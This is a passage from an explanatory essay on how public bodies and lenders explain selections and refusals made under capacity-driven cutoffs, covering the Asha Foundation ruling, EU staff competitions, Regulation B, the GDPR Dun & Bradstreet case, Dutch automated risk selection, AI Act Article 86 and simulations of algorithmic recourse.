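Points are also fairly hard to fake, because an officer checks the documents and IRCC can refuse an application that doesn't support the claimed score. Points for job offers are easier to fake. A candidate who knows she is 50 points short has an incentive to find an employer willing to invent an offer. Under the old rules, an employer usually needed a government assessment of the labour market before an offer could earn points, and NetNewsLedger reports that the federal government considered this route open to abuse. The new rules drop the assessment, but an officer must still be satisfied that the offer is genuine.

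Most candidates respond to the cutoff in ways the department welcomes, such as improving their French or gaining more experience. Unlike taxpayers, everyone in the pool wants to be selected.

Candidates also remain in the pool from one round to the next, so if C misses the cutoff in November, she can use it to decide what to do in December. A Dutch application normally had only one chance of selection, so a cutoff published afterward would have come too late to help the applicant.

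## The Asha Foundation ruling: reasons for refusing one applicant among many

Canada can publish a lowest score because a formula gives every candidate a number. A committee that compares applications by judgement may have no such number, and English courts have had to decide how much it must tell the applicants it rejects. The most direct ruling on this is *R (Asha Foundation) v Millennium Commission*, which the Court of Appeal decided in January 2003.

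English common law, which judges develop through their decisions, contains no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. Estates Gazette's *R v Bristol City Council, ex parte Bailey* describes how the owners of a house failed in their challenge to a council that had refused them a renovation grant without giving reasons. Judges make exceptions where fairness requires reasons, and statutes also impose duties to give them, for instance on lenders. In 1993, when a dental institute challenged the body that funded universities, the High Court described what judges should weigh. Giving reasons can help decision-makers focus and can alert the recipient to a legal flaw. It also has drawbacks, which New Law Journal quotes from a passage that the Court of Appeal later approved in *Asha*. It may overburden decision-makers, demand "an appearance of unanimity where there is diversity",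 require people to put into words "sometimes inexpressible value judgments", and encourage losers to search the text for grounds of challenge.

### The application and the refusal

The Millennium Commission gave National Lottery money to projects marking the year 2000. The Asha Foundation, a multi-faith group in Harrow, north-west London, wanted £10 million to build a leisure, education and community centre on a ten-acre site. It applied in 2000, in the commission's fifth round of capital projects, according to Estates Gazette's *Multi-faith foundation fails to secure lottery funding*. The commission refused on the ground that, in the light of the competition, the application was less attractive than others.

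The foundation went to court seeking "meaningful reasons". The commission's application pack had promised to tell unsuccessful applicants why they had lost. Mr Justice Lightman dismissed the claim in May 2002. According to Law Society Gazette's *Law reports*, he held that this promise entitled the foundation only to "the actual reasons" for the decision, namely that the commission preferred other applications. The commission had weighed many considerations against one another rather than deciding a question of eligibility or fact, and he thought such a judgement could not readily be explained further.

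The foundation appealed and lost again. Estates Gazette's *Asha Foundation fails in bid for lottery funding* reports that Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, sympathised with the foundation's concerns but thought it impracticable to make the commission give more detail. The dispute was over how full the reasons had to be, since the court accepted that the commission had to give some.

### Why the court held the reason sufficient

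The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The commission had a limited fund and divided it by comparing applications, so the explanation for one refusal lies partly in the applications it preferred.
2. A full explanation would set the losing application beside the others, and the loser would need to know a good deal about those to judge whether the comparison was sound.
3. Commissioners can reach the same choice for different reasons, so a full account would also have to report what each of them thought.
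4. Every other losing applicant could ask for the same.
5. This work would outweigh the benefit to the applicants, so fairness requires only that the commission record its preference for other applications.

The third step, reported in the case note *Regina (Asha Foundation) v Millenium Commission*, is the court's view that identifying the separate opinions of committee members would not normally help. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Law reports* on the appeal, the commission had to give details when an application failed its eligibility criteria, so the short reason was enough only when the application lost on its competitive qualities.

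That distinction resembles the one between the two thresholds in Singh and colleagues' rule. An application that fails an eligibility test would fail in any round, regardless of the money available, so its own features explain the refusal. An eligible application that loses might have won against weaker competition or with a larger fund.

The fifth step is the weak point, because the accepted reason offers very little benefit to weigh against the burden. The commission could have sent the same words to every eligible applicant it rejected, including one whose application nobody had read properly. The foundation could not learn from them what to correct or whether the decision had a legal flaw. In Lipton's terms, they cite no difference between the foundation's project and the winning ones.

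### What the ruling allows a letter to leave out

The commission was nevertheless open about the kind of decision it had made. If it had instead written, "We rejected your application because its running costs are uncertain", when several winners had equally uncertain running costs, the foundation might have paid an accountant to fix a problem that would not have lost it the grant in a weaker field. The foundation is less likely to make that mistake with the reason the court accepted.

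*Asha* therefore gives little support to an office that sends feature-only reasons. The court excused the commission from giving a detailed comparison, but it did not have to consider a letter that concealed that any comparison had been made. Lightman's phrase "the actual reasons" counts against such a letter, though he was interpreting one body's promise to its applicants rather than setting a rule for every public body.

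The accepted reason also leaves out the size of the fund. Every winner except the best one was also "less attractive than others". The point at which the money ran out separated the losers from the lower-ranked winners, and the commission referred to that only indirectly, by mentioning the competition. The same omission would matter to case A in the invented office. "Your score was higher than most" would be true whether the office could check 60 cases or 40, but the office selects A only if it can check 60. A comparative reason is complete once it adds that A's score was among the 60 highest and that the office could check only 60 cases.

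The stakes also differ, because the foundation wanted to be selected, while most people would rather not have their benefits or tax returns checked. Being singled out for a check gives someone a stronger reason to ask why than losing a grant competition alongside other applicants. The court did not address selection for checks, so *Asha* can be used there only by analogy.

### When the reason cites only the budget

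Courts have also considered the opposite omission, where an authority cites a lack of money but doesn't explain how it shared out what it had. In the Child B case of 1995, a health authority refused to pay for further treatment for a girl with leukaemia. *Resource Allocation and the Duty to Give Reasons* recounts that Mr Justice Laws said that in matters of life and death it was not enough to "toll the bell of tight resources", and that the authority had to explain its system of priorities. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision, so his remark is not the law, but it shows that a limited budget doesn't explain why this patient was refused treatment rather than another.

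In a related case, Leicester City Council stopped funding six voluntary organisations in 2004. One of them recruited volunteers to work with groups such as the elderly. In January, the council told this organisation that the budget could not cover it and that its work was low priority because it was not "core". Mr Justice Silber found that the council had judged what was core partly by a threshold for how serious a person's care needs were. The council had not told the organisation this, so the organisation's reply did not mention the threshold. He quashed all six decisions because the council had consulted unfairly, but did not decide the separate complaint about inadequate reasons.

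The Leicester case limits how far a public body can rely on *Asha*, even though it concerned the withdrawal of existing grants rather than a competition for new ones. If it is impracticable to explain each comparison afterwards, applicants have a greater need to know the criteria beforehand, so that they can at least work out which of their strengths to put forward.

Later judgments have differed on how far the general duty to give reasons extends. In *Hasan v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry* (2008), a claim about licences to export military equipment to Israel, the Court of Appeal declined to extend the circumstances in which public authorities must publish reasons. The Supreme Court was more demanding in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), where it said that fairness can require a council to explain a controversial grant of planning permission. Neither case involved applicants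 competing for limited places, so neither settles how much an unsuccessful applicant may ask to know.

### Marks in European staff competitions

The European Union recruits many of its officials through competitions in which a selection board marks tests. Angelo Innamorati entered one for Italian-language administrators at the European Parliament. In one test, candidates had 45 minutes to cut a document of two or three pages to a tenth of its length. The board marked it out of 20 and eliminated anyone who scored below 10. Innamorati scored 8.33. When he asked how the board had marked the test, the Parliament told him little beyond his mark.

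In *European Parliament v Angelo Innamorati* (1996), the European Court of Justice reversed a lower court that had annulled a selection board's decision for lack of reasons. The court said that reasons should let the person see whether the decision is well founded and let a court review it. It then divided a competition into two stages. At the first, the board checks diplomas and other qualifications against the published requirements, and it can tell candidates the criteria it used. At the second, it compares candidates' abilities, and the law keeps that work secret to protect the board from outside pressure. The marks express the board's judgement of each candidate, so the court held that disclosing them was an adequate statement of reasons. With a large number of candidates, the board could give the general result first and send marks only to those who asked.

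The court accepted marks alone as reasons because they let a candidate confirm that he had fallen short of what the notice of competition required. Innamorati could do that because the notice stated a fixed pass mark. If the notice had said that the best 150 candidates would go through, he could not have confirmed that 8.33 was too low without knowing the mark of the 150th. The court's reasoning therefore calls for disclosing the cutoff as well as the score when the cutoff depends on capacity.

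Secrecy has not always excused a failure to give reasons, either. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters* (2020), a newsletter from a union of EU staff, reports that the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of another selection board's decision because the board had not given adequate reasons. The EU's recruitment office has also gone further than *Innamorati* required. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, describes a complaint case in which the office sent a candidate her examination paper with the evaluators' handwritten notes so that she could better understand her marks.

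### What losing bidders can find out

Public procurement, in which companies compete for government contracts, comes closest to the comparison that Lord Woolf thought impracticable. Under Article 55 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a company that made an admissible bid can ask for the winner's name and the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid. The public body must reply within 15 days.

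A British dispute shows how much a losing bidder may learn. According to a judgment published by the National Archives, the company RHH bid in 2024 for two contracts to service domestic heating. Price counted for 40 per cent of the score and quality for 60. The notices sent to RHH showed that it had come third on the first contract, with 78.86 against the winner's 93.75, and fifth on the second, with 80.15 against 96.25. RHH ranked lower on the second contract despite scoring higher, because the field was stronger. It could not have seen this if the notices had given only its own scores.

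Procurement bodies can manage this partly because there are few winners. With n applicants and k winners, comparing every loser with every winner takes k × (n − k) comparisons. One winner among ten bidders requires nine comparisons. Ten grants among 100 applicants require 900, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes each. So the directive shows that the burden depends on how many applicants and winners there are and on whether anyone has scored the applications, but it does not refute Lord Woolf.

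### Does the burden remain when software holds the scores?

When a model has scored every case, one comparison replaces the 900, because every loser scored below the same cutoff. The software that made the selection has also already ranked everybody. An office could therefore add a sentence to every letter giving the number of places, the cutoff and the person's rank, with almost no extra work per letter. It would have to save these figures when it makes the selection, or it may end up like the Dutch finance ministry, which can no longer reconstruct who was selected and why. Saving the figures and adding the sentence would be a small burden compared with the one in *Asha*.

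The other drawbacks of giving reasons, listed in the passage that the court approved, also shrink. A single ranking hides no disagreement among commissioners, and a rank is a number, so nobody has to put a value judgement into words. The fear of litigation is harder to dismiss, since a person who learns that she missed a grant by one place will look closely at her score. But judges can limit challenges through the standard they apply. In a 2026 judgment on the competition for a lottery licence, which Local Government Lawyer describes, the court held that the losing bidder had to show that the score or the decision was manifestly wrong, and that criticising the evaluator's reasons was not enough.

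The burden argument still has some force when the applicant asks why she got her score. The Dutch benefits office would have found it much easier to state an application's rank than to explain its score. The argument also applies where a model only draws up a shortlist and people then choose from it, as staff long did with American tax returns, because the final choice may again depend on judgements that nobody scored. Neither difficulty excuses leaving out the number of places, which is usually the easiest fact about the decision to state.

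### The other applicants' confidentiality

Even when computing is cheap, the other applicants still have an interest in keeping their affairs private. To explain to a benefit claimant why it picked her and not her neighbour, the office might have to reveal the neighbour's income or debts. Even the procurement directive lets a public body withhold information that would harm fair competition or a company's legitimate commercial interests.

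In *Innamorati*, the court justified the secrecy of comparisons between candidates on a different ground, the need to protect the board's independence. A scoring model has no members whom a disappointed candidate could lobby, so an office that uses one would have to justify secrecy by the privacy of the other people in the pool, or by the risk of evasion that the Internal Revenue Service cites.

Privacy is a strong objection to giving a detailed comparison, but only a weak one to stating the cutoff. Canada publishes the lowest score in each round without naming the person who had it. If an office tells A's owner that it had 60 places and that A was among the 60 highest of 1,000 cases, it reveals nothing about any other particular case. The risk grows as the number of places falls. With only one place, the cutoff is the winner's score, and in a small town the losers may well know who won.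 In such a round, an office could tell each loser her rank without disclosing the winner's score.

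## Credit refusals and automated decisions: what American and EU rules require

The Millennium Commission could lawfully tell the Asha Foundation that other applications were more attractive. An American lender that gave a rejected loan applicant a reason like that would almost certainly break the law, because it has to tell her what in her application counted against her. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but lawyers disagree about whether that right covers being picked for a check.

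### Why an American lender cannot just cite the score

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Telling her that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach its qualifying score is "insufficient".

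Congress had objected to that kind of answer in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, according to which people benefit from learning, for example, that they had lived in the area too briefly, had recently changed jobs or had too much debt. An applicant who knows this can correct a mistake or apply again when her circumstances improve. Learning only that she missed a cutoff helps her little, and a lender could hide discrimination by sending the same sentence to everyone it refused.

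Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, if a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as "age of automobile", just because the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

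These rules also guard against false reasons. For instance, a lender that has enough information to decide cannot refuse an application as "incomplete". For some refusals, a reason that names only the applicant's features is the whole explanation. If a lender automatically turns down anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, and a larger lending budget would not have changed the decision.

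The bureau has also issued two circulars on algorithms. In 2022 it told lenders that using a model too complex to explain does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they cannot just tick the nearest item on its sample form. Circulars are guidance, so the bureau can withdraw them without amending the regulation. Lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation and commentary require them.

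### A reason that changes while the applicant does not

A scoring system may use a dozen factors, and an applicant may have done poorly on most of them, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. In the first, the lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The reasons for refusal are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages for all applicants instead.

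Suppose a lender scores applicants only on income and credit history. An applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history, for a total of 50. The lender refuses her whether the cutoff is 55 or 70.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for history | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above a cutoff of 55 | 22 | 35 | 2 | 5 | Credit history |
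| Just above a cutoff of 70 | 34 | 38 | 14 | 8 | Income |
| All applicants | 26 | 33 | 6 | 3 | Income |

With the first method, her main reason changes from credit history to income when the cutoff rises, although nothing in her application has changed. Her shortfall on a factor is

shortfall = (average among those just above the cutoff) − (her own points),

and only the first term depends on the cutoff. Between 55 and 70, the average for income rises by 12 points and the average for history by only 3. If both averages rise in a straight line, the two shortfalls are equal at a cutoff of 60, and above that income becomes the main reason. With only two factors, a lender might list both and merely change their order. With a dozen, a factor could drop off the list altogether.

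Both reasons are true. Each is a contrastive explanation whose foil is an applicant who only just got a loan, and moving the cutoff to 70 changes what kind of applicant that is. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot give the cutoff by itself as a reason, but the first method uses it to decide which reason the applicant reads.

She cannot tell this from the letter. If she applies in March, when the cutoff is 55, the lender tells her that the problem is her credit history, and she may spend months improving it. If the cutoff has risen to 70 when she applies again, the lender cites her income instead. She could reasonably conclude that the first letter was wrong or that the lender makes up its reasons.

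The letter also leaves out how much she would have to improve. At a cutoff of 55, raising her history to the comparison group's average of 35 would bring her to exactly 55 points and get her the loan. At a cutoff of 70, raising her income to the group's average of 34 would leave her at 64, six points short, so she could fully address the stated reason and be refused again.

The second method avoids the switch because the averages for all applicants do not depend on the cutoff. But it can also give the less useful reason. At a cutoff of 55, it gives income as the reason, even though applicants who barely qualified averaged 22 points for income and she received 20. The method explains why her score is low compared with all applicants' scores, but not why the lender refused her and accepted those who barely qualified.

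A lender could also keep using old averages. The commentary lets it calculate them while developing the scoring system or while using it, and sets no deadline for updating them. If the lender calculated its averages when the cutoff was 55, it might still cite credit history after raising the cutoff to 70. It is debatable whether credit history would still count as an accurate reason.

The omission is more serious for an applicant close to the cutoff. An applicant with 27 points for income and 33 for history would get a loan at a cutoff of 55 but not at 70. When the lender refuses her at 70, the first method again gives income as the main reason. That fairly explains why someone just above the cutoff got a loan and she didn't, but not why the same lender would have accepted her when the cutoff was 55.

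Many lenders set their cutoffs by expected losses and costs, and those cutoffs may not depend on capacity. But a lender with a fixed sum to lend could approve the highest-scoring applicants until the money ran out, much as the invented office allocates its 60 checks. Staff capacity can also matter. Some lenders score applications first and have staff assess those in a "gray band" between clear approval and clear refusal. If an employee then refuses one, the reasons given to the applicant must come from both stages. If a lender widened the band whenever it had more staff, whether a person read an application would depend on capacity, and Regulation B would not require the lender to tell the applicant so.

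A lender could mention the cutoff voluntarily, because the word "insufficient" rules it out only as a substitute for specific reasons. The safest place for it would be a separate sentence, since the listed reasons must relate to scored factors. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is a precedent for this separation. It requires lenders that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, and the CFPB warns that this disclosure does not replace the specific reasons. The applicant may therefore get her score and two lists of factors without learning what score she needed.

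### What the GDPR lets people ask

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of every kind, including credit decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Pels Rijcken quotes the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

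The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result could be enough.

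If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. The company cannot decide on its own to withhold its cutoff as confidential.

### Does the explanation have to include a capacity-driven cutoff?

The first argument for including the cutoff rests on the words "actually applied". An office that ranks 1,000 cases and takes the top 60 applies a two-step procedure, and an account of how it calculates scores covers only the first step. The court's own example also supports including the cutoff, because without it nobody can work out how different someone's data would have had to be to change the result.

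Advocate General Richard de la Tour, an adviser to the court, had put the point more strongly in his September 2024 opinion. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a formal advice from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, relies on that opinion. It summarizes the opinion as requiring information complete enough for the person to verify a causal link between the method and criteria used and the result. A list of features would not meet that requirement for case A in the invented office, because the selection of case A also depended on the number of places.

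However, the court was writing about how a company uses someone's personal data, and the number of caseworkers is not data about A's owner. The court's example of a sufficient explanation also concerns changes in the person's data. An office could therefore tell A's owner how much lower her score would have had to be without mentioning that the figure depended on staffing. It could add that the court wanted explanations to be concise, and that describing leave rosters would not help anyone contest a decision.

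It is also unclear which "result" the law requires someone to explain. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment and the phone company refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders nearly always follow it. If the result is the score, the agency can explain it fully without knowing any lender's cutoff, but if the result is the refusal, the explanation is incomplete without the cutoff.

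The argument for disclosing the cutoff is stronger than the argument for disclosing capacity, because the court's example relies on the cutoff for the period in question. The reason the cutoff was at that level is further removed from her data, and the judgment does not clearly cover it. But an office that leaves capacity out should at least avoid suggesting that the same change will be enough next time.

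### Is selection for a check a decision at all?

All of this helps the person only if Article 22 covers the decision. A refused loan or phone contract may well qualify, but someone picked for a check hasn't yet lost anything legally. The Dutch finance ministry raised this problem with the data protection authority after Pels Rijcken's advice of March 2024, and the authority replied that October.

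It read "decision" broadly, as any choice by an automated system that has consequences for an individual. Sending a tax return for manual checking is such a choice, and so is letting one through. A system that marks 1 per cent of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99 per cent, by putting them in the low-risk group.

The authority then narrowed the ban by asking how serious the consequences are. Being selected does not change anyone's legal position. Supplying more information, waiting longer for a tax assessment or going through an ordinary check does not normally affect a person significantly. Neither does a higher chance that the office will find an error, because anyone who applies for money or files a return can expect that their figures may be checked. If an official who properly understands the selection reviews the case before anything else happens, the eventual decision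 is no longer solely automated.

According to the authority, some consequences could still be significant, such as an unannounced home visit triggered only by the automated selection, sharing the selection with other public bodies, or a selection in one year that leads to selection in later years. The authority considers whether a type of decision could affect people significantly and does not require proof that one did so in a particular case.

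The old Dutch benefit checks look doubtful by these standards because they could bring delays and lasting marks, and because the reviewers did not know why the model had picked an application. However, the authority was advising on income tax and did not rule on those checks.

Its argument about foreseeability is also weaker in a marginal case. A taxpayer can foresee that she might be checked, but not that she will be checked because a backlog has cleared. The authority could answer that she only needs to foresee being liable to a check. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the check was a surprise, but she still wouldn't know why she was checked.

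*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study paid for by the Dutch interior ministry, describes the objections to the advice. The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt argues that the test should be how far the profile influences what an official does, whether or not the official understands the model. If someone is investigated only because the algorithm selected them, the selection may itself be an automated decision. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani see some merit in both readings, but think the case law better supports treating selection as a decision whenever it significantly affects the person.

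The Dutch government sided with the authority. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025), a set of answers to parliament, two state secretaries wrote that selection falls outside the ban if officials use it only to see whether they need to act, and if any consequences come only after a meaningful human review. They also accepted that, without transparency, people cannot find out whether or how automated selection contributed to a decision.

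### A duty to give the reason for the selection

If selection is outside Article 22, someone picked for a check probably cannot rely on *Dun & Bradstreet*. She may still be entitled to a reason. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law only if they meet five conditions:

- They have looked for discrimination and dealt with the risk of it.
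- They keep checking for discrimination afterwards.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after a meaningful human review.
- It does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The person can find out about the selection.

The last condition rests partly on the Dutch duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. If a risk selection led an office to consider a decision or to handle an application in a particular way, the office must tell the person why it selected them by the time it announces the decision. The authority also wants automatic tax assessments to state that risk selection played a part in preparing them, so that people whose returns were not checked would know about it too.

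An explanation of "why it selected her" should probably include capacity. The authority describes the sorting of tax returns as trying to find the best division between checked and unchecked returns, given both risk and capacity. It also expects an office to state which rules it used, the logic behind them and why they are relevant. The tax authority's second, capacity-based selection is one of those rules, and a letter that cited only the taxpayer's deductions would leave it out. This is an inference from the wording of the advice, in which the authority does not discuss such a letter.

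An office does not have to give the person its reason before the decision if doing so would defeat the purpose of the check. A law could also allow the office to give a more abstract reason to protect enforcement, but in October 2024 the authority knew of no Dutch law that did this. A general provision lets public bodies restrict people's rights themselves, but the authority considered it invalid because EU law requires the legislature to set the limits. A Dutch office that wants to keep its cutoff secret therefore has a weaker legal basis than the American tax service, for which Congress has passed a specific exemption.

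### What Dutch public bodies do in practice

Drouen and colleagues studied whether public bodies meet the five conditions. They sent a questionnaire to 86 bodies and held group discussions with 11. Of the 50 that answered the question about automated risk selection, 22 per cent said they used it and 10 per cent did not know. The researchers call the survey results indicative because of the low response, and they did not examine the tools.

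According to the discussions, most of the tools exist to make the best use of limited staff. There are always few inspectors compared with the people and businesses they supervise, so the tools help decide whom to inspect or which applications a person should read. The sources don't show how each body sets its cutoff, but limited capacity is a common reason for having one.

All but one of the bodies were struggling with whether to tell people about the selection and how much to say. Their decisions did not mention it, though a few bodies were working on adding the information. Some mentioned algorithms in a privacy statement or listed them in the public algorithm register, but several thought the register would benefit few citizens.

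Many of the bodies use selection only to set priorities, but those priorities determine whether an official judges a file at all. The bodies thought selection has no effect on how the official judges the file, and so saw little connection between it and the decision that follows. They may be right about its effect on the official's judgement.

Some bodies had better reasons for silence. They worried that disclosure would increase distrust of the government or help people evade checks. One body uses an algorithm to choose clients for extra help and mixes in some at random. It hides the scores from its advisers so that they meet each client without prejudice, but an adviser then cannot tell a client whether she was chosen for her features or by chance. Elsewhere, officials do not see the decision tree behind a selection, again to prevent prejudice. This conflicts with the authority's view that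 a reviewer must understand how the selection works. A body could avoid the problem by having the computer add the reason to the final letter after the official has decided.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a newer right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

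Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an office can't avoid it by having an official review each case. Its wording also fits a capacity-driven cutoff better. A ranking model's role in a busy office is to determine who gets a limited number of places, and that number is arguably a main element of the result. An office might still claim to comply by writing that "the system ranked your file and a member of staff then assessed it", without mentioning how many places it had.

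Checks raise the same difficulty as before, because the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If the Dutch authority is right about ordinary checks, most of them would fail this test too. Tax checks may fall outside Annex III.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date is now less certain. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and if the rules for classifying them are also postponed, the right may be of little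 practical use before December 2027.

Even then it may miss many of the tools in the Dutch study. Most of the bodies told Drouen and colleagues that their tools were not part of an AI system, and that many were simple decision trees. A tree learned from past cases could still be AI under the Act, but one that staff wrote by hand probably is not, even if the number of people it selects depends on how many inspectors are working.

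## Simulations of advice to applicants when places are limited

Computer scientists use the term "counterfactual explanation" for the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, such as "had your income been €3,000 higher, you would have been accepted". Advice based on such a statement is called recourse.

The usual way to find that advice treats the model as a function f, which returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse" when given an applicant's features x. A program then searches for the altered features x′ that

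minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = 1,

where the cost measures how hard the change would be. Nothing in the formula refers to time. An applicant refused in March may need until September to act on the advice, and the method assumes that whatever would have been enough in March will still be enough then. That is reasonable for a fixed rule, but not for a capacity-driven cutoff.

### One applicant and four possible Septembers

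Suppose a training scheme has ten places. In March, applicant E scores 0.55 and the lowest score accepted is 0.62. The scheme tells her to reach 0.62. She raises her score to 0.62 and applies again in September.

| What happens by September | Places | Applicants above 0.62 | Cutoff | Result for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant changes | 10 | 9 | 0.62 | Accepted |
| Five other refused applicants also reach exactly 0.62 | 10 | 9 | 0.62 | One chance in six |
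| Three strong newcomers apply | 10 | 12 | 0.66 | Refused |
| The budget covers only seven places | 7 | 9 | 0.66 | Refused |

Apart from a possible tie, the advice described March accurately in all four rows, but it was a reliable forecast only in the first. In the second row, the cutoff doesn't change, but E will probably still miss out because the scheme gave several people the same target and had only one place for them. In the last two rows, the cutoff is 0.66 for different reasons, and only the reason in the last row involves capacity.

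### Fifty rounds with ten places

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Setting the Right Expectations*. They replaced the condition f(x′) = 1 with f(x′) ≥ s, where f now gives a score and s is the k-th highest score in the round. Each simulation began with 100 applicants, who had two numerical features drawn at random, and ran for 50 rounds. In each round, ten applicants won places and left, everyone else received advice on how to reach that round's cutoff, and 8 to 12 new applicants joined. The team ran each setting 20 times.

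They measured what they call recourse reliability:

reliability = (previously refused people who reached the last cutoff and got a place) ÷ (all previously refused people who reached the last cutoff).

Fonseca and colleagues give no overall failure rate, but reliability was very low in some settings. In one, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability fell over time in every version of this setting. It was close to zero when each refused person had at least about a 50 per cent chance of acting and at least nine newcomers arrived each round, although the cutoff hardly moved.

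A rough calculation shows why. After the first round, 90 people receive advice. If half of them follow it, 45 reach the old cutoff. About one of ten newcomers will beat it, which leaves nine places for those 45 people, so four in five of them fail. They stay in the pool with the same score, and the next people to follow the advice compete with even more people at that score. E's second September is a smaller example of the same problem.

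Reliability was higher when people hit their targets only roughly, since fewer of them tied. It was lower when people close to the cutoff were more likely to make an effort, because more of them crossed it. Easier advice also tended to be less reliable, since more people could follow it. The paper's summary reverses this last finding, but its definition of the setting and its detailed results suggest that easier advice was less reliable. More newcomers generally lowered reliability, but when effort depended on closeness to the cutoff, having fewer newcomers lowered it.

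The cutoff fell steadily when people followed the advice approximately and only eight or nine newcomers arrived for ten places. The advice then worked, but people put in more effort than they needed to.

Fonseca and colleagues give a condition for a stable cutoff, which is that the expected number of applicants above the last cutoff equals the number of places:

(expected number above the last cutoff) ÷ k = 1.

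The simulations kept the number of places, k, at ten, so the cutoff could move only if the number of applicants above the old cutoff changed. But changing k moves the cutoff just as directly. If ten applicants are above the old cutoff and the scheme loses three places, the cutoff has to rise even if nobody has followed any advice.

### Advice that aims away from the last cutoff

A system could try to predict the next cutoff and advise people to reach it. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, built a program that learns to do this by trial and reward. One part sets a target score for everyone refused in a round, and another looks for the easiest changes that would reach it. The reward is higher when more people carry out the advice in full and when more of those people get a place.

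The simulated applicants are more realistic than those in the earlier work. They have ten features, some harder to change than others, and they can fail to make a change, wait before reapplying or give up. Each simulation starts with 20 applicants, and every round has nine places and ten newcomers. Advice to reach the most recent cutoff worked for about 40 per cent of those who carried it out. With one of the three standard methods for finding which changes to recommend, it worked for about 60 per cent.

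Ceccon and colleagues also ran a test that drew applicants' starting features from German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records, and from synthetic records made to resemble it. The first two rows below are their averages. The last two come from multiplying those averages, so they are approximate.

| German Credit test | Advice to reach the last cutoff | Advice to reach the learned target |
|---|---|---|
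| Refused applicants who carried out the advice and reapplied | 78% | 40% |
| Share of those who got a place | 43% | 89% |
| Got a place by following the advice, per 100 refused | about 34 | about 36 |
| Carried out the advice for nothing, per 100 refused | about 44 | about 4 |

The learned target hardly changes how many people get in, because better advice doesn't add places. Far fewer people do everything they were told and still fail, but mostly because many people never reach the target. Some of the other 60 people in the right-hand column may have tried to reach it and fallen short, and the last row doesn't count their effort.

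Advice that has to hold for longer is harder to follow. When the advice was about 95 per cent reliable, 71 per cent of refused applicants carried it out if it had to hold for one round, and 45 per cent if it had to hold for five. Part of that drop may be because people with five rounds to act can also wait longer. When changes were harder to make, the figures were 30 and 25 per cent. Ceccon and colleagues argue that advice should either be permanent or come with an explicit expiry date.

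In one sample run of eight rounds, the cutoffs were 0.46, 0.63, 0.60, 0.63, 0.56, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.54, although there were nine places every time. After the first round, the program advised people to reach 0.63, which was the next cutoff, perhaps because some of them had reached it. After the second round, it advised 0.60, which was lower than the latest cutoff and also matched the next one.

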